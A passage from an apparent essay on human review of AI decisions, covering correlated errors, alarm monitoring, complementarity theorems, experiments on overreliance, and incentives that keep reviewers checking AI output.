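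The AI also flags women without cancer, which leads to extra readings and needless recalls. Suppose it flags 300 of these women, and the arbiter calls 30 back for tests. The arbiter has then read 304 extra images to find 3 cancers, which is about 100 readings and 10 needless recalls for each cancer found. This removes 3 errors but adds 30, so it improves the process only if missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as a needless recall. Most people would probably agree that it is, but the screening programme also has to pay for the arbiter's time.

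The guarantee that the AI can't reduce detection is also not a reason for a hospital to buy it, because an AI that flagged 3% of the cleared images at random would meet the same guarantee. The random AI would find less than half a cancer on average, for the same number of extra readings.

The AI's benefit depends on the readers working as carefully as they did before. Suppose they relax a little because they know the AI will check after them, and catch 52 cancers instead of 56. If the AI and the arbiter still recover 3 in 14 of the missed cancers, they find about 4 of the 18, and the total is 56, the same as without the AI. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warned in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* that computer aids can make decisions worse in ways that common methods of assessment miss. One such method would be to count only the cancers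 that the AI added, which would show a gain of 4 here when the real gain is zero.

### Errors that people and machines share

A reviewer or arbiter adds less the more often they go wrong on the same cases as the AI. Engineers have long worried about such shared failures, because they build dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail.

The mathematician John von Neumann treated the problem in lectures that appeared in print in 1956. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he considered feeding the same information to three copies of a machine and taking the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

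3η² − 2η³

With η at 10%, the majority vote of three judges is wrong in 2.8% of cases, provided their errors are independent. If the errors overlap, voting can be less accurate than relying on a single judge. Suppose each pair of judges is wrong together on a different 5 of 100 cases, and the judges make no other errors. Each judge is still wrong on 10 cases, but the majority is wrong on 15.

The step that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability ε, the error after a vote is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Von Neumann considered a long calculation that repeats this step many times. If ε is below one sixth, the error can settle at roughly ε + 3ε², which is about 10% when ε is 8%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. These figures assume favourable wiring. The construction he could rigorously prove needed ε below 0.73%. It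 also roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the chain, which he called impractical.

Von Neumann also pointed out that a machine can't be more reliable than its last part, since that part produces the output. He got around this by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines and reading off what most of them carried, so that no single part determined the output. A hospital can't easily do the same, because usually one physician decides. Lines that branch from a single line all carry the same mistake, so von Neumann had to shuffle the lines before each new vote. Three reviewers who have all read the AI's verdict before forming their own may likewise share its mistakes.

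Working separately isn't enough to make errors independent, however. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that different people write to the same specification without consulting each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

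P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the separate failure rates gives the right joint failure rate only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

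The discrepancy is tiny for the coins but much larger for good software. In one of their calculations, which assumes a certain spread of difficulty across inputs, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a cut of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five that the independence formula gives. For inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

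People and AI systems may also find the same cases hard. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, and that the AI and the reviewer each get 5% of those wrong. On the other 10%, they each get half wrong. Each has an overall error rate of 9.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.9% of cases, but the actual figure is 2.7%. When the AI is wrong, the reviewer is also wrong 29% of the time, even though neither has seen the other's answer.

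That is almost the same r_e as for the swayed reviewers above, but it has a different cause. The swayed reviewers would have made only 3.6% errors if they had never seen the AI's answers, so the process, at 10.9%, about triples their error rate. But if the AI's mistakes fall on cases that are hard for everyone, and the reviewers would have got 30% of those cases wrong anyway, people alone would make 11.1% errors. The process, still at 10.9%, is then a slight improvement. An institution that records only what reviewers decide after seeing the AI's answer can't tell these two situations apart. Hiding the answer until the reviewer has decided would prevent the AI from swaying reviewers, but it wouldn't reduce their errors on cases that are hard for everyone.

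### A backup simple enough to trust

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) examines what an engineer can say about a pair of safety systems when nobody can assume they fail independently. It discusses Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor, so this is another arrangement in which a second channel can add a shutdown but can't cancel one.

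Even if both systems failed on only one demand in 1,000, nobody could claim a joint failure rate of one in a million. A failure of the primary system suggests that the situation is a difficult one, which makes a failure of the secondary more likely as well. Littlewood and Rushby get round this by asking a different question about the simple system. Instead of how often it fails, they ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. If p_A is the complex system's failure rate and p_B is the probability that the simple one is imperfect in this sense, then

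P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If p_A and p_B are known, they can be multiplied because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. A failure of the complex system on a particular demand therefore doesn't change the chance that the simple system has a fault. If p_A is one in 1,000 and engineers put the chance of a fault in the simple system, p_B, at one in 100, the chance that the pair fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

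No human reviewer is perfect, so the bound doesn't cover ordinary review. It might cover a very simple automatic check used alongside the reviewer, such as a rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. The bound would then apply only to the errors that the rule defines, and the rule wouldn't catch a wrong dose below the maximum.

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse aircraft systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex component and raises an alarm when it detects a possible fault. Here they add a term, M, for the rate of failures that come from parts the two share, such as a sensor that feeds both. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where F is the component's failure rate and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Improving the monitor does not reduce M. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary of a scan, and never the scan, has a similar problem,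 because errors in the summary can mislead the doctor too.

A monitor's false alarms can also be dangerous. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus was stalling repeatedly and rolling violently when a monitoring system wrongly classified the roll data as faulty. This triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. But suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

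*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) extended the engineers' notion of diversity to people who work with a computer's advice. In this setting the "monitor" is a person, and the calculation includes how that person reacts to alarms.

### People who monitor alarms

Signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people and instruments detect faint signals, distinguishes an alarm's sensitivity from its threshold. The *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the alarm's average reading for real events and its average reading for harmless cases, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the reading at which the alarm goes off. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms, so catching more events with fewer false alarms requires a more sensitive alarm.

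Consider a poor alarm with a d′ of 1, watching 10,000 cases. What it can offer depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases that are real events:

| Base rate | False alarms per 100 harmless cases | Events caught | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 778 of 2,000 | 800 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 39 of 100 | 990 | about 1 in 26 |
| 1% | 1 | 9 of 100 | 99 | about 1 in 12 |

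When events are common, half of the alarm's alerts are correct. When events are rare, the designer of the same alarm has to choose a threshold that makes nearly all its alerts false or one that misses nearly all the events. Catching 90 of the 100 rare events would require a threshold so low that about 6,000 harmless cases would also set off the alarm, and staff might as well check everybody. If staff look only when the alarm sounds, the process can never catch more events than the alarm does, however good the staff are.

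Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the alarm together, as two noisy channels whose noise is partly correlated. In their setting, a control room or flight deck, the alarm alerts a person, who examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that the best threshold for the pair is different and depends on how the person monitors and how busy they are. Adjusting the threshold to the person's workload can bring large gains. This is a strong argument for judging the whole process, because an engineer who improves the alarm in isolation can make the process worse.

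According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person working with an alerting system may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are relatively rare. This is hard when the events to be detected are rare, because a system set to miss few of them raises more false alarms. Too many false alarms also cause alert fatigue, which leads people to ignore correct alerts too.

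A poor alarm can still help someone who uses it well. Suppose a person has a sensitivity of 2 and can see the alarm's actual reading, not just whether it went off. If ρ is the correlation between the person's noise and the alarm's, someone who combined the two perfectly would reach a sensitivity given by

d′² = (d_h² + d_a² − 2ρ·d_h·d_a) / (1 − ρ²)

where d_h and d_a are the sensitivities of the person and the alarm. With a d_a of 1 and no correlation, the result is 2.24. If the person allows false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, this raises the number of events caught from 64 in 100 to 72. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is exactly 2, the person's own sensitivity, and the alarm adds nothing.

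An experiment in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* is consistent with this. People and an automatic alarm watched for abnormal states while the people also performed a tracking task. The person and the alarm used information that was independent, partly independent or the same. Their combined sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

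People don't combine evidence perfectly, and they do worse when their sources overlap. Suppose a tenth of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a blood test is four times as likely to be positive in patients who have it as in those who don't. After a positive test, the probability of disease is about 31%. An AI then reports that the disease is likely, based on the same test. A doctor who treats this report as new evidence counts the test twice and arrives at 64%.

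*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. It splits the effect of an AI's advice into the value of what the advice adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using it badly. If the AI and the person draw on mostly different information, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, so its advice should be withheld until the AI is good enough. With high overlap, giving the person the advice is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. In this model, then, a weak but informative AI helps people who double-count only if its information is mostly new to them.

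### Theorems about combining two judgments

Several papers prove general limits on what a person and an AI can achieve together. These limits narrow the conditions under which an unreliable AI can contribute, but none shows that such an AI is useless.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, built the model described earlier, in which the team's error on each type of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's. They prove that complementarity is then impossible in any of these situations:

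- The person and the algorithm each have the same error rate on every type of case.
- One of them is at least as good as the other on every type.
- The person gives the algorithm's advice the same weight on every type.

In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. On one of two equally common types of patient, the doctors are off by 1 and the algorithm by 0.35. On the other, the doctors are off by 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.65. If the doctors mostly follow the less accurate grade for each type, the team is off by 0.79, worse than either alone. If they mostly follow the more accurate one, the team is off by about 0.53, still worse than the algorithm alone.

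In their example, complementarity appears only when the two have more sharply different strengths. If the doctors are off by 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.2 and 0.8, the team is off by 0.45, even though the averages and the way the doctors weigh the advice haven't changed. But Donahue and colleagues also give an example in which both do worse on the same type of patient and the team is still off by 0.45, because the doctors' errors vary far more than the algorithm's.

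The escalation example fits this account. Its trigger divides cases into two types, those sent to review and those not. When the trigger catches 95% of mistakes, the AI is wrong on 3.4% of the unreviewed cases, and people would be wrong on 3.1% of them. People are then better on both types, so complementarity is impossible. At 96%, the AI's error rate on the unreviewed cases drops to 2.8%, below that of people, and the process outperforms both people alone and the AI alone.

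In this model, the team can beat the algorithm overall only if the person is better than the algorithm on some type of case. On that type the team can at best equal the person, so complementarity means that at least one group of patients gains nothing from the AI and may well be worse off. In the 0.45 example, the doctors' error on their stronger type of case rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

Donahue and colleagues show when complementarity is possible, but an institution would like it guaranteed. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg ask whether good confidence estimates are enough to guarantee it in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They consider yes-or-no questions and parties who are *calibrated*, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 90%, the answer is yes in 90% of such cases. A fixed rule turns their probabilities into a verdict, for example by following the more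 confident party, averaging the probabilities, or taking a vote.

Their theorem concerns rules that never do worse than the *least* accurate party in any situation where everyone is calibrated. To meet even this low standard, a rule must always follow the same party, except where another party is completely certain.

This is surprising, since following whoever is more confident sounds so sensible. A small example shows how it goes wrong. A doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient has a disease:

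| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 |
| 5 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 45 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 patients to whom the doctor gives a 90% chance of disease, 45 have it, and of the 50 to whom the doctor gives 20%, 10 have it. The same is true of the AI. Each alone makes 15 errors. When they disagree, the one that gives 90% is more confident, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is, but it is always wrong. Following the more confident one therefore produces 20 errors. Averaging does too, because the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, which is still above 50%.

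Calibration describes each party separately. The doctor's 90% estimates are accurate across all the patients who receive them, but not across those on whom the AI disagrees. Anyone who had compared the two parties' records would have noticed that, in this example, a disagreement always means no disease. Using that knowledge would cut the errors to 10 and so achieve complementarity. As Peng and colleagues say, a guarantee requires either independent judgments or data on how the parties' predictions and the true outcomes are related. Nobody can ensure that a person and an AI judge independently, so in practice a guarantee requires the data. A hospital that designs a trigger from the AI's confidence scores alone is taking a risk, even if those scores are calibrated.

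The exception for certainty allows one simple protocol, in which one party decides everything and the other may override only the decisions it is certain are mistakes. Being very confident isn't enough, because a 95% estimate can be far off in the very cases where the other party disagrees. A human reviewer may not meet this standard, because people can feel certain and still be wrong.

The add-only protocol guarantees only that detection won't fall, so it is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result even though it doesn't always follow one party. They count all errors equally, and by that measure the screening example got worse, with 3 fewer missed cancers but 30 more needless recalls.

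Ferrario's *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (June 2026) proves that no protocol can achieve complementarity if its final output is always one of the parties' answers, no matter how accurate the parties are or how well the protocol chooses between them. This appears to rule out complementarity for escalation, where the final answer is either the AI's or the reviewer's, and for most arrangements in which a person accepts or rejects advice.

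The theorem follows almost directly from Ferrario's choice of benchmark. The usual definition compares the team's average error with that of the better party. Ferrario instead compares the team, case by case, with whichever party did better on that case, and then averages. Suppose a person gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, an AI gets 30 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. A protocol that always picked the right answer when either party had it would make 5 errors. By the usual definition, it beats the better party by 15 errors. By Ferrario's, it scores zero, because a protocol that picks one of two answers can at most equal the better one on each case. Such a protocol can still beat both parties on average, as the escalation example does with a 96% trigger.

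Ferrario acknowledges that both benchmarks are legitimate and address different questions, and recommends the stricter one where errors in individual cases matter, as in medical diagnosis. In one of Ferrario's examples, the better party has an average loss of 2 and the team has a loss of 1, so the team improves on the better party. But it fails the stricter benchmark, because on every case one of the parties had given an answer with a loss of 0 and the team didn't use it. The stricter benchmark seems too demanding as a test of whether to adopt a process, because nobody knows at the time which answer is better, so a hospital couldn't choose to rely only on whoever will be right.

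A protocol can sometimes beat even the strict benchmark by producing a new answer. If the true value is 10, a person says 8 and an AI says 14, their average of 11 is closer than either. But if the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the two parties give it probabilities of 60% and 80%, any estimate between them is worse than 80%. Ferrario proves that, for a broad class of scoring methods, no rule that stays between the two estimates can beat both, so a rule has to be able to go beyond them. If two independent sources each start from even odds and arrive at 80%, their combined evidence supports about 94%. Going beyond both is justified only to the extent that their evidence is separate, and if both have read the same blood test, the right answer is still 80%.

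## Models and experiments on whether a worse AI makes people check more

The calculations so far held reviewers' error rates fixed. If reviewers check more carefully when they know the AI is poor, replacing a good AI with a worse one might do little harm, or even help. There is some evidence for this, but the effect is less dependable than Ferrario and colleagues' remark about scrutiny suggests.

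### A model of the decision to check

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who has to decide whether a job candidate is good enough to hire. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1, and the recruiter uses it to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then go with the more likely answer, or make an effort that costs C and always reveals whether the candidate is good.

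If a right decision is worth 1, checking yields 1 − C, and choosing the likelier answer without checking yields the probability that it is right. The recruiter therefore checks only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter is already sure enough that checking isn't worth the effort.

A number, a, describes the AI's precision. Scores have density a·s^(a−1) among good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) among the rest, so a higher a pushes the two groups further apart. An AI that recommended everyone scoring above one half would be right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a, which is 75% when a is 2 and 87.5% when a is 3. If half of all candidates are good, then

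P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

For the 75% AI, this probability is s, and every score is equally common. With C at 0.1, the recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of candidates. Decisions on the other 20% are wrong 5% of the time on average, so 1% of all decisions are wrong. With the 87.5% AI, uncertainty falls faster as scores move away from 0.5, so the recruiter checks only scores between 0.25 and 0.75, about 41% of cases. The errors are now the good candidates who score below 0.25 and the poor ones who score above 0.75, who together make up 0.25³, or 1.6%, of all candidates.

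| Cost of a check (C) | AI alone is right | Cases checked | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 87.5% | 16% | 93.8% |

The worse AI leads to slightly better results when checking takes little effort. But when checking takes a lot of effort, the better AI does better, because the recruiter accepts most of the worse AI's answers without checking them.

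Dell'Acqua proves that the joint accuracy of a recruiter and an AI is U-shaped in the AI's accuracy. Joint accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and also when the AI is flawless. With C at 0.1, joint accuracy is lowest when the AI is right about 85% of the time.

Even where the worse AI leads to fewer errors, the reduction is very small and takes many more checks. With C at 0.1, switching to the better AI saves 70 checks for each extra error. Avoiding those 70 checks is worth as much to the recruiter as seven right decisions, so the recruiter is better off with the better AI. Only someone who benefits from the checks without paying extra for them, such as an employer on a fixed contract, would prefer the worse one.

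The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that checking always gives the right answer. If 5% of checks go wrong and the recruiter checks the same cases as before, joint accuracy is 95.0% with the weaker AI and 96.4% with the better one, because the weaker AI leads to twice as many chances to make a mistake. The weaker AI loses its lead once more than about 1.4% of checks go wrong. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that infallible checking is a simplification, and argues that the tension between AI quality and effort would survive without it. That is correct, but in this example the tension no longer favours the weaker AI.

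The other assumption is that the base rate leaves people in doubt before they see the AI's answer. Suppose only 4% of cases are real events, roughly as rare as sepsis in the emergency departments described earlier, and C is still 0.1. With a useless AI, a person would never check and would miss every event, because answering "no event" is right 96% of the time. When events are this rare, people need a reason to check, and a better AI gives them better reasons. With the 75% AI, the person would check 9% of cases and catch 47% of the events, while with the 87.5% AI, they would check 8% and catch 76%.

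### The experiment with recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform, paying each their usual rate for an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications were built from the records of people who had taken a mathematics test in an OECD survey of adult skills.

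Chance decided whether a recruiter worked with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a perfect one, or none. The instructions disclosed the AI's accuracy. Recruiters assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI's help, with feedback after each, and then 32 more without feedback. Only those 32 counted, and the analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The averages, adjusted for differences between recruiters, were as follows:

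| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent clearly longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, but there was no clear difference in how much of its contents they clicked on. It is less certain that the extra time made them more accurate. The one-percentage-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap on the confidence-weighted scale, which gives most credit to correct decisions made with high confidence, is borderline (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controls for).

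Recruiters with the 85% AI did about 11 points worse than that AI would have done alone. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, and in this experiment the answer seems to be yes. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have done better than everyone in the experiment, except perhaps those with the perfect AI. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who knew it was right more than 99% of the time, overrode it on about 15% of applications and were wrong each time.

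The averages also imply, roughly, that recruiters corrected half of the 85% AI's mistakes and overturned a fifth of its right answers. With the 75% AI, they corrected nearly all the mistakes but overturned almost a third of the right answers. That correction rate seems too high for people who got 28% of decisions wrong unaided, so these estimates may be fairly inaccurate. Still, in both groups most of the final errors seem to have been right answers that recruiters changed to wrong ones. A worse AI may therefore lead reviewers to correct more of its mistakes but also to overturn more of its right answers.

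Experienced recruiters account for most of the weaker AI's advantage. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience, the 75% AI raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the rest, the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% AI by 2.5. These estimates are imprecise, but they fit the idea that extra effort helps only people who know what to look for. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

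Dell'Acqua's detailed results don't really support the summary's claim that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. The weaker AI's benefit was about the same in the first 16 of the 32 applications as in the last 16, while the extra time recruiters spent fell from 12 to 8 seconds per application.

### Imperfect alarms and aids

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have much more evidence, mainly from alarms and simple diagnostic aids. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled experiments in which people could verify a machine's output against other information. When the machine performed worse, people checked its output more often and followed it blindly less often. This fairly directly supports the idea that low reliability raises scrutiny.

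Schuler found that people's response to an alarm depended on how often alarms were correct, and their response to silence depended on how often silence was correct. A single accuracy figure combines these two rates. The estimated slopes suggest that checking depends more strongly on how often silence is wrong (−0.90) than on how often alarms are false (−0.52), although the difference was only marginally significant.

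An alarm that rarely misses anything can therefore lead people to stop looking while it is quiet. Human-factors researchers call this *complacency*. It often develops when a system works properly for a long time before its first failure, so people are paying least attention when the failure comes. Training does not seem to prevent it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found over-reliance on automation even among trained experts in aviation, medicine and process control, and found that standard remedies did not eliminate it. Schuler links inappropriate use of automation to accidents including the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California.

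False alarms can instead lead to *disuse*, in which people neglect a machine that could help them. Ray and Wilson (2026) attribute one form of disuse, alert fatigue, to irrelevant alerts as well as excessive ones. People then check the alerts less, as Dell'Acqua's rule predicts. If only 5% of alerts are correct and C is 0.1, a real event is too unlikely after an alert to justify a check. Kaiser Permanente's nurses do follow up alerts at a risk of 8%, presumably because missing a deterioration is far worse than reviewing a chart unnecessarily, and because reading those charts is their job.

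People also underuse good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants sorted cases into two categories using an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity of 3, equivalent to being right about 93% of the time if both categories are equally common and it favours neither. Participants using the aid still performed poorly, close to the level expected from the least efficient ways of combining two judgments that the researchers considered. Pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently.

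Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid that is less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites their review and other work for a threshold of around 75%, or a sensitivity of 1.35. Above the threshold, people with an aid tend to outperform people alone, though they often do worse than if they had just followed the aid. People depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but they may still depend on it below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it.

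This complicates the claim that low reliability triggers scrutiny. Someone who followed Dell'Acqua's rule, with even odds and checks that took little effort, would check nearly everything a very bad aid produced. Real people seem to check more as the aid gets worse, but not enough, so below some level of reliability the aid adds more errors than their extra checking catches.

However, 70% is not a general pass mark. An AI that is right 70% of the time might help a novice who is right half the time and hinder an expert who is right 95% of the time. A single accuracy figure is also of little use when events are rare, as with the sepsis alarms. In *Separation Management*, another meta-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) examined whether there was a valid standard for judging the accuracy of software that warns air traffic controllers when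 aircraft may come too close. They recommended also looking at other measures, such as the share of alarms that are correct.

### How people react to errors they see

Alarms repeat the same simple task, so users can learn how often the alarms fail. Generative AI does many different tasks, often failing at easy ones and succeeding at hard ones, which may make its reliability harder to judge.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Each person saw the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest of the ten or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

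People relied less on the tool when they had seen it fail more often, but only slightly. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Their bids for that chance fell by only 6 cents, compared with the 20-cent drop in its value. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool, and some may have disliked gambling. Even so, the bids suggest that people undervalued the tool by a lot after one error and by only a little after five.

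Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more, partly because earlier studies, including *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), had found that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more when it fails at something easy. The experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool, not how carefully they would check its work, but people will find it hard to check an AI in proportion to its reliability if they don't have a good sense of how reliable it is.

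### Overestimating the AI

Dell'Acqua's model shows how much a wrong belief about the AI's accuracy can matter. Suppose C is 0.1, and the recruiter has the 75% AI but thinks it is the 87.5% one. The recruiter then checks only scores between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the cases, and joint accuracy drops from 99.0% to 93.8%. This drop of more than 5 points compares with a difference of only 0.6 points due to the AIs themselves. If the recruiter instead mistakes the better AI for the weaker one, joint accuracy rises to 99.9%, but the recruiter checks 73% of candidates. Dell'Acqua proves that underrating the AI never reduces accuracy in this model, though only because the model treats checks as infallible.

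Qi and Wang make beliefs the centre of their model. A worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes a set-up time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends a time t reviewing the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale translates into performance on this task. If it fails, the worker puts things right with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successes per hour is therefore

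(1 − e^(−αs − t)) / (t + t₀)

The worker knows the AI's scale but may be wrong about α. Qi and Wang prove that if the worker's belief about α is accurate, a larger AI never reduces the number of successes. If the worker underestimates the AI, a larger one still helps, but by less than it could. If the worker overestimates the AI by enough, a larger one can reduce the number of successes, even below what the worker would achieve alone.

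In the following example, set-up takes an hour, an hour of review corrects 63% of the AI's failures, and the worker has 100 hours. The overconfident worker's estimate of α is about 1.9 times the true value.

| AI alone succeeds | Successes, accurate belief | Share of projects that succeed | What the overconfident worker believes | Successes, overconfident | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
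| No AI | 32 | 68% | – | 32 | 68% |
| 10% | 33 | 67% | 19% | 33 | 61% |
| 30% | 38 | 62% | 50% | 30 | 30% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 74% | 50 | 50% |

When the AI improves from 10% to 30%, the overconfident worker stops reviewing altogether and successfully completes fewer projects than with no AI. A worker with an accurate belief about the AI completes more. In this sense, joint results fall because the worker overestimates the AI, not because of the AI's quality.

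Qi and Wang count successes, but a patient or customer cares whether their own case succeeds. Even when the worker's belief about the AI is accurate, the better AI lowers the share of projects that succeed from 68% to 50%. The worker has chosen to do more projects less carefully, which is sensible if failures have no consequences. Where a failure can do serious harm, an accurate belief about the AI is not enough to make the process reliable. An institution would also have to limit how many cases each person handles, or give failures more weight when it rewards workers.

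Qi and Wang offer some evidence that people overestimate AI. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. In a 2026 study by Marcoccia and colleagues, unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. There is also plenty of evidence that people underestimate AI, including the case of the recruiters who overrode an almost perfect one.

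### Paying people to check

Even people who know exactly how good an AI is may not check it unless they have an incentive to. In a model from Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation that needs its staff to make an effort may deliberately invest less in the AI's reliability. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) described a related problem, the *human-AI contracting paradox*, in which it costs more to motivate people to look for an AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

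Suppose a check costs a worker effort worth 50 cents and always catches the AI's mistake. The employer can see whether the final answer is right but not whether the worker checked it, and pays a bonus R for each right answer. If the AI errs at rate p, checking raises the worker's expected bonus by p·R, so the worker checks only if p·R is at least 50 cents. R must therefore be at least $5 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer pays this bonus on every case when the worker checks, because the final answer is then always right.

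The checks may still be well worth making. If a mistake costs the employer $200, a check that takes 50 cents' worth of effort saves $2 on average, even at an error rate of 1%. But the employer won't pay $50 to save $2. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation in this position may reasonably delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

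Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the payment needed to keep a worker's effort at a given level grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. This holds for any bonus scheme in which payment depends only on which answers were right and never falls below zero, so that the employer can't fine the worker.

Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small random share of tasks, ρ, and pay the worker a bonus, b, for correcting each one. Checking then earns the worker an extra ρ·b per task on average, whatever the AI's natural error rate. In the example above, planting mistakes in 5% of tasks with a $10 bonus would be enough, because the extra 50 cents per task equals the cost of the effort.

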